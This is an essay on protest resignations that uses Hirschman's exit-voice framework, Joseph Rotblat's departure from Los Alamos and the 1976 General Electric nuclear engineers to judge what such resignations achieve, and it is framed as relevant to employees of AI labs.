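# Protest resignations by scientists, engineers and officials, and what they imply for AI labs

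## What is a protest resignation?

In a protest resignation, someone who objects to what their institution is doing leaves their post and tells somebody outside the institution why. Weapons scientists, safety engineers, government officials, scientific advisers, auditors and lawyers have all done this. More recently, so have employees of frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The standard American example is Attorney General Elliot Richardson, who resigned in 1973 rather than carry out President Nixon's order to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor in the Watergate affair. In February 2025, several federal prosecutors resigned after the Justice Department ordered Manhattan officials to drop corruption charges against the mayor of New York, Eric Adams. One of them, Hagan Scotten, wrote in a letter quoted in NPR's *When is it time to have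 the courage to quit?* (2025) that the department would eventually find someone "enough of a fool, or enough of a coward" to file the motion, but that it would never be him.

### Where the boundaries run

Suppose Ruth is an engineer at a company that makes relief valves for chemical plants. To meet a delivery date, her managers cut the pressure test for a new valve from ten days to two. Ruth knows that faults often appear after the third day. She tells her manager, then the head of engineering, then the chief executive, and all three turn her down. Taking a concern to successively higher levels of the same organisation is called up-the-ladder reporting. Ruth then resigns and explains her reasons to a trade newspaper. This is a protest resignation because she gave up her post over the company's conduct and outsiders know that was her reason.

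Now suppose she resigns for the same reason but tells people she wants more time with her family. This is a quiet exit, even if she tells her manager the true reason in an exit interview, because nobody outside the organization hears it. Marine Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold took early retirement in 2002 and cited family reasons. Four years later he said publicly that he regretted not speaking out at the time against invading Iraq, as Yvonne Chiu of the US Naval War College recounts in *Exit as Voice* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020).

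If the company offers Ruth a job and she declines it because of the two-day test, she has refused to join. She may make the same moral judgment as someone who resigns, and she may publish it, but she has no work to withdraw and little inside knowledge to share.

Ruth could instead keep her job and send the test records to the safety regulator. That would be whistleblowing, which means disclosing specific wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, whether or not the person disclosing it leaves. Some definitions are broader than others. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) covers current and former members and includes reports to a company's own hotline, while Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* requires that the person was not authorised to contact the recipient. If Ruth resigned in protest and also handed over the records, she would be doing both. If she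 resigned and told the newspaper only that the company had lost its respect for engineering, she would be protesting but not whistleblowing, because she would not have disclosed any specific wrongdoing or danger.

If she openly refuses to sign the valve's certificate and stays in her job until the company fires her, her departure is a dismissal for dissent. President Trump fired Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, in January 2017 after she made public a memo opposing his travel ban. In *Muslim Ban or Otherwise*, Benjamin Davis writes that she no doubt expected to lose her post for it. He adds that her memo was part of her work in the role, whereas a resigner's statement comes after the fact. The distinction between resignation and dismissal is less clear when an employer says "resign or we will fire you". In *Follower's Choice*, Barbara Kellerman counts the resignation of the University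 of Virginia's president, James Ryan, as exit with voice, though he left under pressure. Such cases are weaker evidence of what a freely chosen departure achieves.

Finally, suppose Ruth retires on schedule at sixty-five and criticises the company's testing two years later. Her criticism may be valuable, but her retirement is not a protest resignation, because she neither left over the objection nor voiced it when she left. The classification depends on the reason and its timing, whatever the departure is officially called. Major General John Batiste formally retired in 2005, but according to Chiu he turned down a promotion to do so and cited his opposition to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and to Iraq policy, so he counts as a protester. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, made a protest resignation in December 2018, after the announcement of a withdrawal from Syria, with a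 letter that newspapers printed in full. He then kept silent about the president until June 2020, when he condemned the use of force against demonstrators near the White House. Jeremy Adelman's *Listen Closely* treats this episode as a demonstration of the power of voice, but the 2020 statement was not part of the protest resignation, because it concerned events that happened after he left.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

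The usual vocabulary for these choices comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's book about how people respond when firms, organisations and states decline. Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or try to change it from within (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit, in which customers stop buying a bad product, revenue falls, and managers find out that something is wrong. Loyalty is the attachment that makes a person put off leaving, which allows time for voice to work.

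The book is persuasive largely because of its account of who leaves first. When a state school gets worse, the parents who notice soonest and care most are the ones who would have pressed the head teacher to fix it. They are also the most willing to pay for a private school. Once they leave, the school has lost a few pupils but most of its effective critics, so it faces little pressure to improve.

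Staff can leave in the same order. Suppose Ruth's team has ten engineers, three of whom would object to a two-day test. Ruth and one other objector resign, and the company replaces them with people who know about the short test and take the job anyway. The team still has ten engineers, but only one objector. *Should You Resign?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, draws this conclusion about at least six federal prosecutors who resigned in January 2026. An immigration agent had killed Renee Good, and the Justice Department had pressed for an investigation of her widow instead of the agent. The post argues that every principled resignation is "an adverse selection" in which the good leave, the bad stay, and the institution rots.

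But staying can wear voice down too. The same writer concedes that people who would refuse one large betrayal often give way to a series of small ones. They attend the meetings and sign the forms, and what they once found intolerable starts to feel normal. The only objector left on Ruth's team may no longer object in two years' time. The political scientist Peter Feaver still favours staying, at least for military officers. His *Resign in Protest?* (2017) argues that officers already have ample recourse in advising their superiors, and that staging a civil–military crisis to advertise a policy difference would very rarely serve the country better.

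In a later essay with the same main title as his book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) points out that silent exit carries almost no information, since the supplier learns at most that somebody was dissatisfied. It may not learn even that if unhappy customers circulate among equally bad suppliers, because each gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. The same could happen in an industry whose firms keep hiring one another's disillusioned engineers. Voice carries detail, and Hirschman thought it most useful where producers do not yet know how to do the job well. He also expected people to use voice where the public interest is at stake, for example by complaining about an unsafe car when they would simply not buy an ugly one.

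The threat of exit can instead make voice stronger. Adelman traces this idea to Sir James Steuart, an eighteenth-century economist who observed that rulers began to honour their debts once bankers could move their money abroad. The bankers' complaints had not changed, but rulers now stood to lose money by ignoring them. An employee's threat to resign works the same way if the employer believes that she would leave and that her departure would do harm. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters that he would leave the day his government told him it did not trust him, and the White House backed down. Threats can also fail, as one did in 2019, when the Secretary of the Navy and an admiral threatened to resign if President Trump kept interfering in the discipline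 of a Navy SEAL, according to Chiu's essay in The Strategy Bridge. Neither resigned, the secretary lost his post anyway, and the SEAL kept his insignia.

Theorists still disagree about how much the power of voice depends on the ability to exit. Some hold that people have power only if they can leave easily. Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that these theorists overlook how people with few ways out turn to collective action. Hirschman had observed something similar in American parties. In 1972 the Democrats farthest from the centre had no other party to go to, so they fought harder within their own and won the presidential nomination for George McGovern. An engineer with few other employers to choose from therefore has less power to threaten resignation, but she has more reason to organise her colleagues.

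### What a resignation does

When Ruth does leave, her departure does four separate things, any of which can matter when the others do not.

A protest resignation withdraws the employee's labour. How much this harms the company depends on the employee's replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work as well and as soon. Suppose Ruth, an engineer, resigns in protest over a valve her company makes. Shipments stop if she is the only engineer there licensed to certify it, until the company finds another, but if four colleagues can also certify it, her resignation delays the valve by an afternoon.

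The engineer also withdraws her endorsement when she resigns. Customers who know that a respected engineer works on the valve take some comfort from it, whatever she privately thinks. Diplomats give their endorsement more directly. Many have had to publicly defend policies they disagreed with, as The Foreign Service Journal (2022) notes. Lawyers have a formal procedure for taking back an endorsement, called a noisy withdrawal. The lawyer drops the client and notifies outsiders, often disowning earlier documents, but doesn't reveal confidences.

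Resigning is also a costly signal. Anyone can complain, so a listener cannot easily tell a serious objection from a minor one. But if Ruth gives up a job worth some amount *c* to her, in pay, standing and friendships, purely over the test, then the objection matters more to her than *c*. An observer who can estimate *c* learns the minimum for how seriously she takes the danger. A public resignation can also create common knowledge, as the Marginal Revolution post points out. Colleagues who each had private doubts now know that the others know of the problem too.

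People who resign in protest can lose a lot. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied American officials in their book *Resignation in Protest* (1975) and concluded, in a passage that Davis quotes, that "ethical autonomy" was more likely to bring ostracism than respectability. The more people stand to lose by resigning, the more credible their protest is, and the fewer of them resign. Observers should give a resignation less weight when the resigner already had a better offer or finds protest rewarding in itself. Hirschman's essay describes how, at times of public excitement, people come to feel political action as a benefit instead of a burden. Even a resignation that involves great sacrifice is evidence only that the resigner is sincere, so Ruth could still be wrong about the valve.

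Finally, resigning changes what Ruth may say. Serving American officers must refrain from political speech in their official capacity, and most employees owe their employer some discretion. Leaving relaxes these limits but doesn't always remove them. Retired officers remain subject to military law, and companies may ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars them from criticising the company. Ruth also loses access to new information, such as next month's test results. What she already knows does the most good if it reaches a receiving body, meaning a legislature, court, regulator, board or market that can act on it. The Marginal Revolution post compares Richardson's resignation in 1973 to lighting a beacon, and expresses doubt that anyone is left to respond to one.

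### Five outcomes

A resignation can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so a single verdict of "it worked" hides too much. Five outcomes allow a fairer comparison:

- The conduct stopped. The company restores the ten-day test before it ships any valves.
- The conduct was later corrected. The valves ship, and a recall follows a year afterwards.
- Outsiders learned something new. The regulator had not known about the two-day test and now does.
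- Rules or institutions changed. The regulator sets a minimum test period for every manufacturer.
- The person only ceased to take part. Another engineer signs the certificate and nothing else happens.

Several of the first four can occur together, while the fifth applies only when none of them does. The resigner may not see the fifth as failure. Tufts University's summary of Hirschman, *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, lists an end to complicity among the benefits of exit. Scotten expected a substitute to file the motion, and Dorf on Law's *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025) attributes the integrity of his letter to the fact that he still refused. Philosophers call this clean hands, which means taking no part in an act one thinks wrong, whether or not one prevents it.

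A change that follows a resignation may also have had another cause. If the valve company recalls its product after Ruth resigns, but only because a valve burst in Rotterdam, her resignation did not contribute to the recall. A resignation deserves credit for a change only to the extent that the change would otherwise have come later, been weaker, or not happened at all.

### What the record leaves out

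Quiet resignations leave almost no trace. Until Newbold spoke in 2006, the record showed a general who had retired for his family. Time's *Resignation in Protest*, a review of Weisband and Franck, says that American officials tended to resign without voicing their objections, while their British counterparts often left noisily. Quiet resignations from ordinary jobs are no better documented. *Is Breaking Up Hard to Do?* (Klotz, 2013) sorts employees' accounts of quitting into seven styles. In a "perfunctory" resignation, the employee gives no reason. In a "by the book" resignation, the employee explains the decision to a supervisor, and the explanation normally goes no further.

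Among people who speak out when they resign, the best remembered are those whose departure was followed by something notable. Klotz opens with Greg Smith, who announced his resignation from Goldman Sachs in the *New York Times* in 2012 and kept the bank's chief executive busy with damage control. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the Manhattan Project in 1944, is famous partly because he won the Nobel Peace Prize half a century later. This selection can make protest resignation look much more effective than it is. In an invented example, a hundred people leave over an objection, and twenty of them speak out. Four of the twenty see the institution change course, and those four and one other become famous. Protest resignation then succeeded in four of the five famous cases, but in only four of all twenty.

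Some of these gaps, though, hide cases where resigning or threatening to resign worked. A manager may restore a test because a valued engineer gave an honest reason for leaving in a private exit interview. A threat to resign that succeeds in private leaves no resignation to count. Shultz's threat is on record because he made it to reporters.

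## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave the Manhattan Project, and what followed?

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. He left in December 1944, and people often cite him as the model of a scientist who quit on principle, but almost nobody knew his reasons at the time. He set them out in full only in 1985, in an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a museum has since reprinted in part as *Rotblat Account*. Most of the evidence about his departure comes from what he remembered in his late seventies and afterwards.

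### Why he joined

Early in 1939, while still in Poland, Rotblat found that a uranium atom gives off neutrons when it splits. Each neutron could split another atom, and he calculated that such a chain reaction would take less than a millionth of a second, fast enough for a huge explosion. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. That August he asked his former professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, for advice. Wertenstein would never have done such work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat's conscience, according to the essay excerpted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*. Rotblat returned to his fellowship in Liverpool. After Germany overran Poland within weeks, he set aside his scruples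 and proposed work on a bomb to James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool laboratory.

Rotblat justified working on the bomb as deterrence. He thought that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it, so the Allies needed one too. This reasoning applied only while Germany might succeed. Many of his colleagues had started from the same fear, but they stayed, while Rotblat treated the end of the German threat as a reason to stop.

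In 1943 Chadwick took a British team to America. Under the agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill, only British subjects could take part, and Rotblat refused to become one because he meant to go home after the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, made an exception for him. Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944 and studied the gamma rays that accompany fission there.

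### What happened in 1944

Rotblat began to doubt that Germany would build a bomb when he saw the size of the American effort. Even with its industry intact, the United States was still far from a bomb, so Germany was unlikely to finish one before it lost the war. But he kept working because he could not rule out a German shortcut.

In March he was lodging with the Chadwicks when Groves came to dinner. By Rotblat's account, Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front, and Rotblat felt the project was betraying an ally. Talks with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr also worried him. Bohr used to come to his room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to discuss the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Until then, Rotblat had thought only about Germany. In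 the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1989, he traces his sense of a scientist's personal responsibility partly to these talks.

Rotblat asked to leave after Chadwick, who had moved to Washington and saw secret intelligence, told him that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat said this happened when Chadwick visited Los Alamos in October 1944. The date surprised Sherwin, because the Allied intelligence mission Alsos found direct evidence only when it reached Strasbourg late that year. Rotblat insisted on October and said that the intelligence services had known something earlier. Someone who exchanged emails with Rotblat in his last years reported in The New York Review of Books in November 2005 that Groves's remark had shocked him, but that the German news made him leave.

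### Did Groves say it?

The story of the dinner depends on Rotblat's memory, whose accuracy the historian Barton Bernstein questioned. In Rotblat's 1985 account, Groves called defeating the Soviets the real purpose of the bomb, but in his 1989 account, Groves called it only one purpose of the project. The difference matters because deterring Germany could still have been a sincere aim if the Soviets were one target among several, but if they were the real target, Rotblat had joined on a false understanding. He conceded in the essay that he could vouch for the meaning of Groves's remark but not for the exact words.

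Other evidence makes the remark believable. Groves testified in 1954 that from about two weeks after taking charge he had never had "any illusion on my part but that Russia was our enemy", and that he ran the project on that basis. His appointment diary also records two visits to Los Alamos in March 1944. Stan Norris, who has written on Groves, mentioned these visits in a comment on a blog post by Alex Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, and thought the visit of 25 to 29 March the likelier occasion. Wellerstein finds the remark plausible, though somewhat "too perfect". Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, suggested that Groves might have said it to test Rotblat's loyalty. Bernstein replied that this reading was responsible and that nobody could dismiss it, but he was not ready to embrace it.

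Groves almost certainly held the view and had the opportunity to voice it. It is much less certain that he did so in the words Rotblat remembered. The remark matters less to why Rotblat left than its fame suggests, because he stayed for another eight months after hearing it.

### The dossier, the cover story and the trunk

Chadwick warned Rotblat that his leaving would cause trouble with the Americans, and took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the head of security at Los Alamos, who produced a thick dossier. De Silva's agents had followed Rotblat for months and knew that he visited a woman in Santa Fe. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* names her as Elspeth Bobbs. The agents had concluded that Rotblat was a spy who planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets of the bomb. They also claimed that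 he had left her a blank cheque to finance a communist cell.

Rotblat did know a woman in Santa Fe. He said that he was helping her through a difficult time and that Chadwick had approved the visits, although they broke a security rule. The agents had dated the conversations they reported, so he could show that the conversations were invented. De Silva admitted that the dossier was worthless. The FBI traced the friend to California in 1950, and she denied the story about the cheque. Nobody had cashed it, and Rotblat had left it to pay for goods unavailable in wartime Britain.

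De Silva still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Security officials threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues, according to the correspondent in The New York Review of Books. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, Tola. He had gone to Warsaw to fetch her in August 1939, but she was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel. Her last letter to him dated from that December. The story was true but incomplete, since he was desperately worried about her. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he said goodbye to Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, without discussing his reasons.

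Rotblat's agreement to keep silent about his reasons for leaving may have limited what his departure could achieve. He recalls that some colleagues agreed that the project should stop once Germany was out of the race, but would not take a stand alone because they feared for their careers. An open departure might have influenced these colleagues more than anyone else at Los Alamos, but as far as they knew, he was going home because of his family.

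Rotblat left with his research notes, letters and other records packed in a box. Chadwick helped him put it on the train from Washington to New York, but it was gone when Rotblat arrived, and he never recovered it. Some people suspect that de Silva took it to keep the papers out of Soviet hands. But many of Rotblat's personal papers from Los Alamos survive in the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that he had packed all his documents in the box. Martin Underwood, in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), finds the surviving papers inconsistent with some aspects of Rotblat's account. These inconsistencies make Rotblat's essay weak evidence on points that no other record supports, though they do not show that he misstated his motives.

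### Did he jump, or did someone push him?

Brown's archival research raises a larger doubt, because it suggests that Rotblat's superiors partly pushed him out. Wellerstein reports this argument from a talk Brown gave in 2012. Groves had let several French scientists work on the project in Canada. Late in 1944, after Paris was liberated, they wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was by then a known communist. Groves feared that foreign scientists would spread what they knew abroad, and the affair became a diplomatic dispute between the United States and Britain. It suited Chadwick to simplify matters by removing anyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

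The timing is a problem for this argument, because the French row surfaced in December. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the row cannot have prompted his request, though it could explain why his superiors granted it. Rotblat recalled that Chadwick was unhappy at first, whereas Chadwick would more likely have been relieved if the request had solved a problem for him. But both the October date and the description of Chadwick's reaction come from Rotblat. If he learned about Germany only after the Alsos team reached Strasbourg, his request and the French row fell within weeks of each other, and it is much harder to tell which mattered more to his departure.

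Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, because Rotblat knew more about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, than anyone then in England (Brown, 2025, *The physicist who fought war and cancer*). Chadwick wanted him to revive the depleted department and collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing back from America. Brown does not date the letter in which Chadwick wrote this, so Chadwick may have been making the best of a decision that Rotblat had already made.

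Rotblat's wife, Tola, gave him an obvious reason to want to return to Europe as the Red Army advanced through Poland, whatever the state of the German bomb. In March 1945 he learned in a letter from his brother-in-law that the Nazis had murdered her at Belzec. Rotblat at first qualified his own story, writing that he had left out the personal elements but that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant".

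Brown concludes that the circumstances were "far more complicated" than the essay's account but "no less noble". That seems fair, because none of the other motives rules out the moral one. They do affect how much he sacrificed by leaving. Rotblat put himself under suspicion of espionage, which was serious in 1944. But he also went to a senior post under the man he already worked for, so he gave up much less of his career than someone who resigns into unemployment. He also didn't break at once with everything connected to the bomb. Wellerstein notes that for several years after the war he taught nuclear physics to students who he knew would join the British atomic programme.

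### Was he the only one?

Rotblat's admirers usually say that he was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) states this without qualification. A correspondent in The New York Review of Books wrote more cautiously that Rotblat was the only one as far as he knew.

Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos over the purpose of the bomb, but nobody can show that he was the only one, because people who leave quietly leave little record of their reasons. If Rotblat had died in 1984, his colleagues might have remembered him as someone who went home to look for his wife.

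A few leading physicists refused to work on the wartime bomb at all, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. Meitner had helped to explain nuclear fission, so she understood what she was refusing. Their position was in one way stricter than Rotblat's, because he had helped to start the work in Britain. These refusals have attracted less notice as protests, perhaps because refusing to join is less dramatic than leaving.

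According to CERN Courier, few people inside the laboratory questioned whether to go on, even with Germany close to defeat. The most common reason Rotblat heard was curiosity. Scientists who had spent years on the calculations wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to campaign against its use once peace came. Rotblat thought most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

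### The people who stayed and objected

Some scientists stayed and argued against using the bomb, especially at the project's Chicago laboratory. James Franck chaired a committee there whose leading members were Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch. In June 1945 the committee sent the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, the Franck Report, written mainly by Rabinowitch. The committee urged the government not to use the bomb on civilian populations and proposed international control of nuclear energy. Rotblat (2001) wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that this was the first time scientists had given a collective opinion on the consequences of their discovery.

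Szilard followed it in July with a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists at Chicago and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee signed it, asking Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and give it the chance to accept them before America used the bomb. The petition went up the chain of command but never reached Truman. The army tested the bomb on 16 July, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan in August.

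Neither Rotblat's departure nor the Chicago scientists' objections stopped the bombing. His departure took one experimental physicist from a project with thousands of staff, and in 1945 it had achieved only the last of the five outcomes, which was to end his own participation. The Chicago scientists had many supporters, good arguments and a way to reach a cabinet member, but the project's secrecy kept their objections from Congress and the public, and the officials who received them didn't have to act. The petition stayed secret for years, and nobody published its full text until 1963.

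The two kinds of protest had very different results. The scientists who had objected together already knew one another and had a programme, and after Hiroshima they could speak openly. Groups of them merged into the Federation of American Scientists, and Rabinowitch edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from December 1945. Rotblat counts the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of nuclear energy, as an outcome of the debates they started. The United Nations failed to agree on international control, but the scientists had helped to put a proposal before governments. Rotblat's departure led to nothing comparable, because nobody else knew there was a protest to join.

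### How much of his later work depended on leaving?

Rotblat's resignation is remembered mainly because of his later career. He despaired at the news of Hiroshima, all the more because he had just lost Tola and already knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. According to Brown, Rotblat resolved then to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics. He gave public lectures calling for a three-year halt to all atomic research. He helped found Britain's Atomic Scientists' Association in 1946 and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy. Once Britain decided to build a bomb, the association's vice presidents with ties to the government all but vetoed antinuclear statements, and the association dissolved in 1959.

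In 1950 Rotblat became a professor at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London. Chadwick had tried to keep him in nuclear physics, finally telling him that he was close to election to the Royal Society but would never get in if he left the field. The society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86. By this measure, changing fields may have hurt his career more than leaving Los Alamos did.

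Rotblat did his most important research as a critic after the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in March 1954, which showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. He met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust and found that about 60% of it consisted of rare-earth isotopes. These are products of fission, so he inferred that most of the energy had come from splitting atoms rather than fusing them. He concluded that the bomb had three stages, in which a fission explosion set off fusion, which in turn caused much more fission. He calculated that the last stage increased the radioactivity fortyfold, and he published his findings despite official opposition. His paper contributed to the public debate that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended atmospheric tests by its signatories.

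He did this with data from Japan and no inside knowledge. It helped that he was not working for the government, but most of the wartime scientists had gone back to universities by 1946, and any of them could have done the same without having left the project early.

Rotblat's work on fallout brought him close to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom he had met on a BBC television programme in April 1954. Russell drafted the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, a warning about thermonuclear war that Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died. Rotblat was the youngest of its eleven signatories, and he chaired the London press conference on 9 July 1955 at which Russell announced it. Russell wanted him there because reporters might ask technical questions about the hydrogen bomb, and Rotblat was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. He would have been just as useful in that role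 had he stayed on the project to the end.

The signatories had called for a conference of scientists, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them from ten countries met in the Nova Scotian village of Pugwash, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had offered to host them. They set up a permanent organisation, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and Rotblat was its secretary-general until 1973. Its members came as private individuals and usually met without reporters, so Soviet and Western scientists could talk more freely than official delegates. Western governments at first suspected that Pugwash was a communist front. In 1960 the Soviet side invited Pugwash to a disarmament congress in Moscow, and Rotblat persuaded his colleagues to refuse what he saw as a propaganda exercise. Alexander Topchiev, who had formally delivered the invitation, took him aside afterwards and thanked him.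 British officials came to accept Pugwash within a few years.

Admirers credit Pugwash with helping make possible the test ban and later treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its exact contribution is hard to measure because governments negotiated the treaties and the Pugwash talks were private. Rotblat thought participants trusted one another because they knew each other's scientific work, so his resignation was not what held the group together. Several participants had served on the Manhattan Project, including Szilard, who attended the first conference, and Rabinowitch, who had drawn up its agenda with Rotblat. Both had stayed on the project and argued from within.

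Some friends may have heard the story privately, since Rotblat felt free to talk once he was back in Britain. But he told Sherwin that he had avoided the subject for a long time. He wrote the 1985 essay only because John Holdren, a physicist on the *Bulletin*'s board, made it a condition of doing him a favour. Pugwash was 28 years old by then, but a former editor of the antinuclear magazine *Nuclear Times* recalls in *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* that he had never heard of Rotblat when the issue arrived.

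In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international affairs. His resignation had been public for ten years by then and may have added to his moral standing, but the prize was for the work that followed. He used some of that standing to support Mordechai Vanunu, the Israeli nuclear technician who spent eighteen years in prison for revealing the extent of his country's weapons programme. Rotblat nominated him for the peace prize every year from 1988 to 2004.

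## What happened when engineers and computer scientists resigned in public?

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos under a cover story, but others have resigned in public. In February 1976, three engineers in General Electric's nuclear energy division in San Jose, California, quit together and called in the press. In 1985, a computer scientist left a Pentagon panel on missile defence and published his reasons. In 2018, about a dozen people left Google over a military contract. Because these later objections were public, we can trace how outsiders responded to them.

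### General Electric and the Mark I containment

The three engineers were well-paid middle managers, according to Time's *The San Jose Three*. Dale Bridenbaugh, 44, headed an industry group that reviewed the devices meant to keep radiation inside a reactor. Richard Hubbard, 38, had designed control rooms, and Gregory Minor, also 38, had been responsible for many safety and control systems. They announced they would campaign full time for Proposition 15, a measure on California's June ballot that would curb new reactor construction.

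Their reasons for resigning went beyond one design. Minor said a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had convinced him that certain safety systems were inadequate. All three were also upset by India's atomic bomb test and by American plans to sell reactors to Israel, Egypt and South Africa.

Bridenbaugh's most specific objection concerned the Mark I containment, the strong shell around a reactor that should hold in steam and radioactive material if a cooling pipe breaks. A plain shell has to be large to give the steam room to expand. General Electric (GE) made the Mark I smaller by piping the steam into a ring-shaped tank of water, where it condenses and the pressure falls. While testing a newer design, GE found that the Mark I's designers had not accounted for the sudden loads on the structure when air and steam rush into the tank after a pipe break. Bridenbaugh told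 ABC News, in *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011), that these loads could tear the containment apart.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already knew about this. Its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* dates the discovery to 1975, and the agency wrote to an Iowa utility about the loads that April. Sandford, an executive at the utility, replied that its containment would hold and that the plant could keep running unmodified. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a 1975 report prepared for GE described the company's older containments as "likely to be redesigned and retrofitted". The dispute was about what to do in the meantime. Bridenbaugh told Today that he wanted some plants shut until the analysis was complete, and that he left because GE and the utilities refused.

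In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, a senior official at the NRC's predecessor, had already suggested banning this type of containment. His colleague Joseph Hendrie found the idea attractive but wrote that a ban "would generally create more turmoil than I can stand". The government therefore had much of the relevant information but was reluctant to act on it, so public pressure could do more than another confidential warning.

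GE replied that the three had never raised "any broad concern about their work or about nuclear power" with management. The three said they had told their superiors about their doubts. Both statements could be true if they had reported particular defects without condemning the whole industry. Time also noted that they offered no new arguments at their press conference, and that all three belonged to the Creative Initiative Foundation, a California group that taught reverence for life. Bridenbaugh conceded that its classes might have "sensitized" them to nuclear hazards. These details gave sceptics another explanation for why three experts had quit four months before a vote, but they had no bearing on whether the tank could withstand the loads.

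Senator John Pastore, a longtime supporter of nuclear power who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, invited the engineers to testify before Congress, according to *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale* by the consumer advocate Nader. The hearings ran from 18 February to 4 March and fill 1,797 pages in the committee's *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976). Pastore also invited an engineer who had just resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One engineer who resigned from the agency, Robert Pollard, had objected that its managers disregarded their staff's views. The NRC's chairman first heard of Pollard's allegations and resignation from a CBS reporter during a filmed interview. The agency then assigned two senior officials to investigate (NRC 1976).

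The NRC let Mark I plants keep operating while the analysis continued, and California's voters rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. Shortly before the vote, though, the state legislature had passed milder laws, one of which bars new nuclear plants until there is an approved way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Bridenbaugh by the antinuclear Committee to Bridge the Gap, credits the campaign with this law and describes it as still in force. The campaign probably pushed the legislature to act, but Proposition 15 was already on the ballot when the engineers resigned, so they can take only a small share of the credit.

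The containment problem took longer. The plants' owners formed a group to study it, and the NRC published its conclusions in the *Safety Evaluation Report Mark I Containment Long-Term Program* (1980). GE says it strengthened the steel structures and installed "quenchers", devices that disperse steam as it enters the water. Bridenbaugh had wanted changes like these, but he had also wanted some reactors shut down until they were made safe.

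In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where five of the six reactors had Mark I containments. Three cores melted, and reporters returned to the story of the engineers who had quit 35 years before. NBC Bay Area described their worry as instability in an earthquake. Bridenbaugh was more careful, telling ABC News that he believed the flaws that made him resign had been fixed at Fukushima, though he still thought the Mark I "a little more susceptible" to losing containment than other designs.

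The 1975 calculations dealt with the violent loads just after a pipe break, whereas the Fukushima reactors lost their cooling for so long that the fuel melted. In 1986, Harold Denton of the NRC warned utility executives that a Mark I containment had about a 90% chance of failing in a severe accident of that kind. Fukushima therefore supports Hanauer's general distrust of small containments more than it supports Bridenbaugh's particular objection.

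Measured against the five outcomes, the engineers did not stop the conduct. GE later corrected the design, but the company and the NRC had begun that work before anyone resigned and would probably have finished it anyway. Outsiders learned about a technical problem that the regulator had known about for months, through national newspapers and a congressional hearing. The California law counts as a change in the rules, and the three contributed to it alongside many other campaigners.

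### David Parnas and software that nobody could test

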